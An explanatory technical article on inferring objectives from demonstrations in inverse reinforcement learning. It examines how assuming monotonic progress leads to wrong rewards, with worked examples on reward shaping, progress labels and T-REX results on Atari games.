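# Assuming Monotonic Progress When Inferring Objectives from Demonstrations

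## How are objectives inferred from demonstrations, and where does progress come in?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that develops methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. The record, called a demonstration or trajectory, is the sequence of states, with or without the actions taken, that someone produced while attempting a task. The result is a reward function, which assigns each state or action a number for how good it is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. According to LessWrong's reference page, one of his motives was that humans and animals have no visible reward function, so researchers have to reconstruct it from behaviour. IRL also has a practical motive, because demonstrating a task may be easier than writing a reward function for it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification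 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that for many complex tasks, engineers find it very hard to write a reward function that reliably produces the behaviour they intended.

A demonstration alone does not determine what the demonstrator wanted, so every method has to assume something about how people act. Many methods assume monotonic progress, meaning that the demonstrator's situation never gets worse, either from one moment to the next within an attempt or from one attempt to the next. This assumption provides labels without extra annotation, because a method can treat whatever came later as better. The assumption can be wrong because people drop things, look in the wrong cupboard, put up with dull work for the sake of something later, and sometimes fail.

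### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

Suppose a person wants to get a dripping pan from the table to the sink, with a rug in between. A state is a complete description of the situation, including where the person stands, where the pan is, and whether the rug is wet. An action is something the person can do in a state, such as stepping onto the rug or starting round it. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The reward function assigns numbers to what happens. Say it gives 10 when the pan reaches the sink, −4 for dripping on the rug, and 0 for everything else. The states, actions and reward function, together with the chances of moving from one state to another and a discount rate, make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for the subject.

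The route across the rug takes two steps and the route round it takes three. The way to compare them is to add up the rewards along each. That sum is the return, and most work discounts it, so that a reward shrinks by a factor γ for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, crossing the rug yields −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Going round yields 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the person should go round.

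The value of a state is the return a person can expect from that state onward under a given policy. For someone going round the rug, it is 8.1 at the table, 9 after one step and 10 with one step left. Value rises with every step of this trip, but not of every trip a sensible person makes. Q\*(s, a) is the return a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. At the table, Q\* is 5 for crossing the rug and 8.1 for going round it. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q\*.

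Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to produce behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer sees the behaviour, such as the person walking round the rug, and has to infer the rewards.

### Too many rewards fit

Demonstrations do not uniquely determine the reward values. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formally stated the problem and named its central difficulty, degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. In the kitchen example, any penalty above 0.9 for a wet rug makes the long way round the best choice, so penalties of 1 and 1,000 both fit the behaviour. A reward function that ignores the rug and rewards the person for walking past the window on the far side of it also fits.

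Of the reward functions that could explain a demonstration, the most awkward is the one that is zero everywhere, because it makes every action equally good and so any behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that no single experiment can rule out that an agent's reward is constant. A decade later, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed, with the all-zero reward as its example.

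How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Someone who only wants a robot to copy the person in the same kitchen can use any of the fitting rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the learned reward in the environment where they learned it, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will carry over to a new one. If the furniture is moved so that the way round takes ten steps, the return for going round falls to about 3.9. A person with a rug penalty of 1 now walks straight across, for a return of 8, while a person with a penalty of 1,000 still goes round, although the observer could not tell them apart in the old kitchen.

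### From reward to behaviour

To get further, the observer needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. The simplest assumption, which Ng and Russell used, is that the person acts optimally. This is too strict, because a single mistake would rule out the true reward.

The usual replacement is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions exponentially more often but makes random errors:

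$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The sum runs over all the actions available to the person in state s. The parameter β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal. With β = 1, a person at the table goes round the rug with probability exp(8.1) / (exp(8.1) + exp(5)), about 96%. With β = 0.1, the probability is 58%. Under this model, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which seems roughly right.

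The observer can now use the formula to work backwards from the person's actions to their objective. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person minds a wet rug (penalty 4) or does not (penalty 0). A person who does not mind gets a return of 9 from crossing and 8.1 from going round, so with β = 1 they go round 29% of the time. If the observer sees the person go round, the probability that they mind rises from 50% to 77% by Bayes' rule. A second identical trip raises it to 92%. For longer demonstrations, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions and applies Bayes' rule to the result.

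With β = 0.1, though, the same calculation moves the observer only from 50% to 55% after the first trip. The strength of the conclusion depends on β, which nobody has observed. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods (which keep a probability for each candidate reward) still require the designer to set β by hand. In its experiments on small grid worlds, when there were few demonstrations, the method did best if the designer deliberately assumed a less rational expert than the real one. That makes some sense, because a low β keeps the observer from inferring too much from a handful of actions.

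The observer also can't estimate β along with the reward, because β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of Q\*. A person with rewards twice as large and half the β behaves in exactly the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly concludes that estimating β for people who label comparisons requires a calibration task whose reward is already known. A mismatch between the assumed model of the demonstrator and how the demonstrator really acts is called misspecification, and a wrong β is about the mildest case.

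### Comparing whole trajectories

Objectives can be inferred from demonstrations, and also from judgements that one trajectory is better than another. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that both can be modelled as choices whose probability rises exponentially with their reward. A person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses from all the trajectories they could have produced, while a person comparing two trajectories chooses between those two.

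For two trajectories the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, an old model of preferences from statistics. Write R(τ) for the sum of the rewards along trajectory τ. Then

$$P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_2)}{\exp R(\tau_1) + \exp R(\tau_2)}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Without discounting, the trip round the rug is worth 10 and the trip across it 6, so the formula predicts that the person will prefer the trip round 98% of the time. Only the difference of 4, which is the rug penalty, affects this prediction, because the 10 for reaching the sink is included in both values and cancels. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about a grid world with a rug, where comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives information about the rug but not about the goal.

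A single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations rules out the all-zero reward, which gives every trajectory the same return. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses ranking-based reward learning, which fits a reward function so that preferred trajectories get higher predicted returns. The demonstrations can all be poor, but someone has to rank them. Asking people is slow, so a tempting shortcut is to rank by time, assuming that later is better.

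### Where progress enters

Standard IRL does not assume that each moment of a demonstration improves on the one before. The Boltzmann formula compares the actions available to a person in one state, and has no term that compares the present state with an earlier one. The maximum-entropy model, another common choice, doesn't require improvement over time either. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states, it makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return. Without discounting, a trajectory with a reward of −4 followed by 10 has the same return as one with 10 followed by −4. Skalse and Abate report that most IRL algorithms assume a policy that is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal with a bonus for randomness. These are all assumptions that the person acts well, or nearly so.

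The monotonic progress assumption comes in through other doors, and it takes three forms that are worth keeping apart.

The first form of the assumption is that later states in a trajectory are better than earlier ones. It is used mainly to train progress models for robots, which estimate from camera images how far along a task is. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the most common automatic labelling method, which treats later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. The label is a number from 0 to 1, often elapsed time divided by total time, so a frame three minutes into a ten-minute video gets 0.3. Zhang and colleagues note that such labels take little effort to produce but presuppose that progress is "sufficiently correlated with time". Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) challenge this condition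 in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, arguing that real demonstrations are full of mistakes and corrections. Some ranking-based work also uses a weaker version of the assumption. For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues paired clips so that the one from the better trajectory never started earlier than the other, partly because this favours rewards that rise as the game goes on.

The second form of the assumption is that later attempts are better than earlier ones. Methods that infer objectives by observing someone learn depend on it. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, proposed recovering a reward from an agent that is still improving, and took that improvement for granted. The same year, Brown and colleagues similarly ranked trajectories by when in training a learning program had produced them. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement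 Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, pointed out that many learning algorithms do not improve constantly and that human learners, who make mistakes, may not either. Their method assumes that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction expected to increase its return, which is weaker than assuming actual improvement at every stage.

In the third form, every action moves the demonstrator toward the goal. This form belongs mainly to goal recognition, a neighbouring field that *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines as inferring an agent's goal from a partial sequence of its actions, given a finite list of candidates. An influential approach by Ramírez and Geffner, summarised in *Active Goal Recognition* (2019), treats the observed agent as acting to minimise its costs. In a predictable world where every action has a cost, this implies steady progress,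 because each action on a lowest-cost plan reduces the remaining cost by exactly its own cost. A lowest-cost plan never includes a step that merely undoes an earlier one, so an observer who assumes optimality must read such a step as evidence for another goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) objects that planning is hard and people do only a limited amount of it, which leads them to plans that are poor or fail.

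A version of the third form also appears in robot learning. Behaviour cloning trains a robot to reproduce the demonstrator's actions without inferring a goal. The basic version gives every recorded action equal weight, including mistakes. A common refinement weights each short run of actions by how much it raised the estimated progress. If that estimate came from elapsed time, every run of actions in a successful demonstration appears to make progress, so the weighting achieves little.

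The three forms can fail separately. While a kettle boils for tea, later states are better than earlier ones even though the person does nothing. A cook can take a sensible action, such as reaching for a plate with a dry hand, and the plate can still slip. A beginner may improve from each attempt to the next but still fumble in the middle of each one, while an expert may work smoothly through every attempt without getting better from one to the next.

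### Four departures from steady progress

Backtracking means returning to something that went wrong. For example, someone puts a bowl on a stack, sees it wobble, lifts it off and sets it down again. The part where they undo the mistake and try the step again is a retry. Qin and colleagues describe retries as common in robot demonstrations, where a human operator overshoots with the arm and then corrects. A label based on elapsed time is higher for the wobbling bowl than for the stable stack a second earlier.

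Exploration is acting in order to find something out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries a range of film genres before deciding that they like thrillers most. An observer who takes each early choice as nearly optimal will wrongly conclude that the viewer likes genres they were only trying out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that the random errors in the Boltzmann formula do not cover this case, because they represent an inability to optimise that does not lessen over time when β is fixed. The formula could represent exploration only if β grew as the person learned.

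Sacrifice means accepting a loss now for a later gain. Steinhardt and Evans give the example on the AI Alignment Forum of a student who studies every night to do well in a test. The student may be acting optimally throughout, and their prospects may improve every evening, but their rewards before the test are negative. An observer with records of the evenings but not the test has little evidence of whether the student wants to pass or likes studying.

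A failure is an attempt that ends without reaching its goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café and finds it already closed. If the observer assumes the person knew everything relevant, the trip makes no sense as an attempt to get a drink, and IRL infers some other preference, such as wanting to go for a walk. Labelling the trip by elapsed time would be no better, because reaching the closed door comes last and gets the highest score.

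## When does a good demonstrator make steady progress?

A person can act perfectly and still see their prospects get worse from one step to the next. The Bellman equation, the basic identity of reinforcement learning, gives the exact conditions. It splits the value of a state into r, the reward for the next action, and the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$V(s) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

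The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over chance. Rearranging gives the value a person can expect one step later:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] = \frac{V(s) - r}{\gamma}$$

This is higher than V(s) whenever r is less than (1 − γ)V(s), and lower whenever r is greater.

### Costs, rewards and luck

Steady progress is a very good assumption for tasks where every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting (r = −1, γ = 1). The expected next value is then V(s) + 1, so value rises by 1 per step on average, and by exactly 1 on every step if nothing is random. This follows almost directly from what value means in such a task, which is minus the expected number of steps left.

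The demonstrator doesn't have to be good, because the equation holds for any fixed policy as long as value means the return from continuing that policy. If someone always takes a pointless detour, each step of the detour still brings them one step closer to finishing. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. They train a robot model to predict how many steps remain before the demonstrator reaches a goal, without assuming that the demonstrations are optimal. The negative of this prediction is the value of the demonstrator's own policy.

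The elapsed-time label, t/T, belongs to the same family. It is the value in a task where each of T steps gives a reward of −1/T and finishing gives a reward of 1. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines an expert's value as t/T and states that expert demonstrations have rising values "by construction". This is true by definition, but whether the expert's expected future reward rises depends on the rewards and penalties they receive along the way.

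In the kitchen example with γ = 0.9, suppose the person going round the rug eats a biscuit worth 2 on the first step. Value falls from 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 at the table to 9 after the biscuit. The person has made no mistake, but the biscuit is no longer a future reward. Penalties have the opposite effect. For someone who crosses the rug, value rises from 5 at the table to 10 on the rug, because the penalty of 4 is now behind them and the sink is one step away. An observer who looks only at states can therefore mistake a step that incurs a penalty for one that brings a reward.

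Chance can also lower value. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, ran experiments in a grid world that Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides of the same title. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so a traveller makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step. A traveller ten squares from the goal has about 12.5 steps left. A successful move reduces that to 11.25, while a slip backwards raises it to 13.75. On average, each move reduces the steps left by one, but even a traveller who always chooses correctly sometimes ends up further from the goal.

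Some apparent setbacks are improvements. Ghasemipour and colleagues show a two-armed robot that has to push a peg into a socket. The robot picks up the peg at an angle that makes insertion impossible, and the model's estimate of the remaining steps stays high. When the robot drops the peg, the estimate falls because the robot can now pick it up properly. A measure based on how close the peg is to the socket would have counted the drop as a setback.

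### A key in the wrong direction

The choice of measure matters even when nothing is random and the demonstrator is perfect. For example, a person might start at cell 0 in a corridor of seven cells, numbered −3 to +3, and want to reach +3. A locked door stands between +2 and +3, and the key is at −3. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the person picks up the key on arriving at its cell. The best route takes 9 steps, three to the key and six from there to the goal.

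| Step | Cell | Has key | Steps to go | Distance to goal | Label (t/9) | Average label for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | −1 | no | 8 | 4 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 2 | −2 | no | 7 | 5 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −3 | yes | 6 | 6 | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −2 | yes | 5 | 5 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 5 | −1 | yes | 4 | 4 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 0 | yes | 3 | 3 | 6/9 | 1/3 |
| 7 | +1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 7/9 | 7/9 |
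| 8 | +2 | yes | 1 | 1 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| 9 | +3 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Steps-to-go falls throughout, but distance to the goal grows from 3 to 6 before it shrinks. An observer who measured progress by distance would count the first three steps as mistakes, or conclude that the person wanted to be at −3.

Labels based on elapsed time avoid that error. The person wastes no steps, so t/9 is right at every moment. But a predictor trained on these labels goes wrong if its input leaves out the key, perhaps because the key is in the person's pocket. The predictor receives two labels for cell 0 (0 and 6/9), two for −1 (1/9 and 5/9) and two for −2 (2/9 and 4/9). Its best guess for each cell is the average, 1/3, which is also the label for −3. All four cells from −3 to 0 therefore get the same prediction, which gives an agent no reason to fetch the key. Cells +1 and +2 get 7/9 and 8/9, because the demonstrator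 only ever went there with the key. An agent seeking high predictions walks straight to the locked door and stays there.

The monotonic progress assumption can be true of a demonstration and still produce the wrong objective. Repeated scenes in video cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move several objects, where the first and second picks look nearly identical. The remedy is to include the relevant history. In a second grid world, where a traveller has to collect numbered flags in order, Ng and colleagues made the number of flags collected so far part of the state and used it to estimate the remaining steps.

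### Paying for progress at every step

The simplest way to train an agent with a progress estimate is to use the estimate as its reward at every step. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, an agent that walks to the locked door and waits there forever receives a total discounted reward of 8.8, while an agent that fetches the key and reaches the goal, where the episode ends, receives only 2.8.

Adding the key to the predictor's input would not fix this. An agent standing at +2 with the key could unlock the door for a final reward of 1, but waiting would earn it 8/9 at every step, worth 8.9 in total. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pixels* of a robot that hovers near a target instead of putting the object down. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, avoids a similar mistake by giving the reward for a bulb in its socket only once.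 The bulb stays in place, so giving that reward at every step would reward the robot for standing around until time ran out.

Designers can also penalize the agent for its distance from the goal, which removes the reward for lingering but makes detours heavily penalized. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for a robot arm that has to reach past pillars, and adds a one-time bonus for arriving, partly to offset the penalty for detours. If the bonus is too small, the agent still does better by avoiding the detour. In the corridor, the penalty is 11 for going to the door and waiting, and 23 for fetching the key and finishing, so an agent would need an arrival bonus of about 28 before the key was worth fetching.

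### Paying for changes in progress

The obvious fix is to reward the change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the progress estimate. Waiting then earns nothing, and an agent that retreats loses reward but regains it when it returns. Over an episode the intermediate values of Φ cancel in pairs, as *Fiatlux* notes, so the total depends on where the episode ends and not on the best point it reached. In the corridor, with distance as the measure, the agent loses 3 by walking to the key and regains 3 by walking back to the start.

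The cancellation is exact only without discounting. With γ below 1, the agent pays for the retreat at once and gets the money back later, when it is worth less. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, work out the total over an endless episode:

$$G = (1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \dots\big] - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term is again the reward at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ. In the corridor, with the averaged labels and γ = 0.9, walking to the locked door earns 0.54, while fetching the key and finishing earns 0.34.

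Tan and colleagues conclude that a robot trained this way will reach a high-progress state and stay there, but this depends on how risky the final step is. If the step is certain to succeed, the robot earns something by taking it and nothing by waiting, so it finishes. If the step is risky, the robot may stop short. Suppose the progress estimate is 0.9 and an attempt to insert a part works half the time, for a gain of 0.1. When the attempt fails, the estimate drops by 0.4, and the robot needs five steps to earn that back, by which time it is worth only 0.24. An attempt loses 0.03 on average, so the robot does better by never trying.

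Tan and colleagues saw something similar on three real robot tasks. The robot succeeded 85.0% of the time with a corrected form of the reward, compared with 41.3% without the correction. In the uncorrected case, it learned to stop once it reached a state that was good enough.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also use a plain difference as their reward, in predicted steps-to-go, with γ = 0.9. They did the same algebra but count the leftover term as an advantage, because it keeps the robot in states from which the demonstrator performs well. On LanguageTable, a robot benchmark, practising with this reward raised success from 45% to 75% with 10% more robot time, while eight times as much imitation data raised it only to 60%. That comparison doesn't isolate the leftover term, so the two results are compatible. A pull towards safe, familiar states probably helps a robot that fumbles and hurts one that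 has to take a risk to finish. *Grana* (2026) still uses the plain difference, adding up discounted changes in predicted progress to reward each short run of recorded actions.

Some designers reward an agent for progress but don't penalize it for retreating, so as not to discourage detours. The agent may then go back and forth to collect the same reward repeatedly. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The robot arm among the pillars also has a one-sided reward, but a penalty for distance at every step discourages circling.

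*APEX* (2026), on humanoid robots that climb onto high platforms, blocks the trick by comparing each position with the best one so far and giving the robot credit only for a new best. In the corridor, if every step without a new best carries a penalty of 1, the penalty is 8.1 for waiting at the locked door and 4.7 for fetching the key, so this rule gives the right answer. It would give the wrong answer if the key were eight or more cells from the start.

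### Weighting imitation by progress

Behaviour cloning can also use a progress estimate to weight each recorded action. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a run of actions full weight if predicted progress rises by more than a threshold, partial weight if it rises by less, and zero weight if it falls. *ARS* (2026) groups runs by how far along the task they are and keeps only those with the largest gains in each group, so that stages with large gains don't crowd out the others. Retreats, where predicted progress falls, still rank last within their group. Ma and colleagues instead use a weight that grows exponentially with the change in progress, so a retreat keeps a little weight. Qin and colleagues give an average gain half weight and lower it to zero only at two standard deviations below average.

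Weighting puts retreating actions at risk of being discarded. If progress in the corridor is measured by distance, the rule in *SARM* deletes all three steps towards the key. The only example left at cell 0 is then to walk right, so a robot that can't detect whether it has the key walks to the locked door. If the progress estimate includes the key, each of the nine steps gains exactly 1/9 and the robot copies them all. How much weighting helps in practice therefore depends heavily on how the estimate treats backtracking.

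Even a perfect estimate of value can give the wrong weights, because a change in value leaves out the action's immediate reward. At the kitchen table, the best achievable value is 8.1. Stepping onto the rug leads to a state with value 10, and starting round it leads to a state with value 9, so crossing the rug gains more value (1.9 against 0.9). The right comparison is the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which includes the reward. It is −4 + 9 − 8.1 = −3.1 for crossing and 0 + 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 for going round. Changes in value rank the actions in a state correctly if all of them have the same immediate reward, which is often roughly true of a robot arm but not of people.

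### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues found a way to pay for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Take any function Φ of the state, which they call a potential, and add the following to the task's own reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The extra reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. It differs from the plain change in progress only by the γ in front of Φ(s′), which makes the terms cancel exactly under discounting. Over an endless episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

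The proof, as Klassen presents it, takes a few lines. The Bellman equation for the best achievable return Q\* is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, and its solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a bad policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

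The theorem requires only that Φ depend on the state, so Φ doesn't have to rise along the best route or even be sensible. If the misleading corridor labels serve as the potential and reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1, waiting at the locked door has a total return of −0.33, while fetching the key and finishing has a return of 0.10. The gap of 0.43 is exactly the discounted value of reaching the goal, so the bad labels don't change which route is better.

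If episodes end, though, the potential of the final state has to be zero, because otherwise the agent's total reward includes an extra amount that depends on where it stopped. *Event2Reward* (2026), which uses learned progress as a potential for robots, sets it to zero for this reason. The task's own reward also has to be right. Tan and colleagues avoid the need for a human judge by counting a task as finished when estimated progress reaches 0.95. Shaping then preserves the best policy for that rule, even where the rule is wrong. On a 20-step route, a predictor like the one in the corridor would give the cell in front of the locked door a score of 19/20, which would count as success.

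The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning either. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a standard learner with the extra reward makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimate for every action is higher by Φ(s). A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial estimates. The learner can correct them, but if they start too low, finding the goal even once may take time exponential in the size of the problem. For humanoid walking, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that learning was little faster than when the potential itself was used as the reward, although the results were less sensitive to the size of the reward.

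Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee. *Tev* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks, does so to give credit for partial progress. Any attempt that passes the final check still scores higher than any that fails, but a failed attempt that comes close now scores higher than one that makes little progress. This makes sense when the agent rarely succeeds, because it would otherwise have little to learn from.

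### The jammed peg

The theorem makes it possible to check a limitation that Xu and colleagues state in *Beyond Pixels*. Their system learns a potential φ from as few as five demonstrations. It also counts milestones, which are evenly spaced levels of φ, and the count m never goes down. A second potential Ψ(m) adds up the bonuses for the milestones reached. The full reward is

$$R' = R + \big[\gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big] + \big[\gamma\,\Psi(m') - \Psi(m)\big]$$

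Xu and colleagues write that this assumes progress never falls along the best trajectory. In their counterexample, a peg jams on its way into a hole, and the robot has to pull it partly out and try again at a better angle. While the robot pulls the peg out, φ falls and the first bracket is negative, and they take the second bracket to be zero. They conclude that the combined signal "discourages optimal recovery strategies".

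This can't be right as a statement about which behaviour is best, because Xu and colleagues prove in the same paper that their reward preserves the optimal policy for any γ below 1, without requiring φ to rise. Suppose the peg jams at φ = 0.8, and the robot can withdraw to 0.5, return to 0.8 at the right angle, and then finish for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and leaving milestones aside, the three steps earn −0.35, 0.22 and 0.20, for a discounted total of 0.01. Pushing on the jammed peg forever earns −0.08 per step, for a discounted total of −0.8. Withdrawing is better by 0.81, the same as its advantage under the original reward.

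The milestone bracket is also nonzero. While m stays the same, it equals (γ − 1)Ψ(m), a small penalty at every step. The penalty is the same whether the robot pushes or withdraws, so it favours neither. But it undoes much of the benefit of milestones, which Xu and colleagues introduced to preserve credit for progress. Under ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the end receives almost the same reward as one that never touched it. With γ = 0.9, a milestone bonus of 1 adds 0.9 on arrival and then subtracts 0.1 per step, which eventually cancels the whole amount. The robot keeps some of the credit only if the episode ends early.

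The limitation still applies to learning. The immediate reward for withdrawing is −0.35, against −0.08 for pushing, and a robot that has never completed the task doesn't know that withdrawing leads to a better outcome. Wiewiora's equivalence shows how much this matters in a simple case. Consider a learner that replaces its old estimate completely after each try and always picks the action that looks best. After trying withdrawal once, it pushes six times before withdrawal looks better again. With γ = 0.99, it pushes 48 times. This delay matters on a physical robot, but it doesn't make the objective wrong. Xu and colleagues also mention tasks such as attaching four table legs, where a potential learned from one order makes the others look worse. Here too, equally good orders remain equally good, although the robot may be slow to discover them.

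*Beyond Pixels* makes the monotonic progress assumption earlier, when the system learns φ. The search favours potentials that rise over time during the demonstrations and whose shaping rewards are rarely negative. If every demonstration goes smoothly, the peg's depth in the hole is a good candidate, but it will fall during a withdrawal. If some demonstrations included a jam and a recovery, the same search would favour a potential that rises as the robot pulls the jammed peg out, provided that the potential's inputs could distinguish a jammed peg from one going in straight.

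## What is inferred when later attempts are treated as better?

When someone practises a skill, the easiest way to rank their attempts is by date. An observer who assumes that later attempts are better gets 66 preferences from twelve attempts, one for each pair, without asking anyone to compare them. The objective the observer infers then depends on how many of those pairs are in the wrong order and whether the errors have something in common.

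The best-known method for learning from such a ranking is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published in 2019 with the aim of letting a machine outperform its teacher. Ordinary IRL infers a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a robot trained on that reward performs only about as well as the person it watched. T-REX instead infers a reward that is higher for better-ranked demonstrations, and a robot trained on it can continue the improvement beyond the best one.

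### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX starts with trajectories ranked from worst to best. It uses only the states, which in a video game are the screen images, not the actions. A neural network assigns a reward r̂(s) to every state, and training adjusts the network in three steps.

First, the program picks two trajectories at random and cuts a clip of equal length from each, between 50 and 100 observations long in most of the Atari games. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory "better". This step turns 12 games into 6,000 training pairs, though the label is sometimes false because a player can lose a life in the middle of a good game.

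Second, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the two sums into a probability that the label is right. (This presupposes that people prefer whichever trajectory has the larger sum of rewards, which is itself open to doubt.) The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, added up over all pairs. If R̂(w) and R̂(b) are the sums for the worse and the better clip, the loss simplifies to

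$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\big(1 + e^{\hat R(w) - \hat R(b)}\big)$$

If the worse clip has a sum of 2 and the better one a sum of 3, the label has a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the sums are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

Third, the program changes the network to lower the loss, then repeats the process. Once the reward is fixed, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trains a new agent to maximize it.

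*TROFI* (2025) reuses the loss to add rewards to a fixed data set that has none. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces the pairs with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which lets a person mark a late attempt as bad.

### A clock would fit every label

Even when the ranking is perfect, T-REX's rule for choosing clips favours rewards that rise during the game. The rule is that the clip from the better game must not start earlier than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues used it in seven of the eight Atari games and found that it worked better than choosing clips freely. It also avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the beginning of a good one.

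The rule rather strongly favours rewards that rise during the game. A network that ignored the quality of play and gave higher rewards later in the game would order every training pair correctly, except for ties where both clips start at the same moment. This is because the clip labelled "better" never starts earlier than the other, so its total reward would never be lower.

The screen has no clock, and Brown and colleagues also hid the score and the number of lives. But many games contain other signs of how much time has passed. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the screen with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing, while the screen with the lowest had none missing. In Space Invaders, the screen with the lowest predicted reward was the very start of a game. Relying on these signs does no harm in these two games because bricks and aliens disappear when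 the player scores. It would do harm in a game where time can pass without the player achieving anything.

### The Atari results

The demonstrations came from partly trained PPO agents. The table gives game scores, and those for T-REX are from the best of three training runs. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which crowd workers watched pairs of games and picked the better one.

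| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the crowd ordered correctly | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

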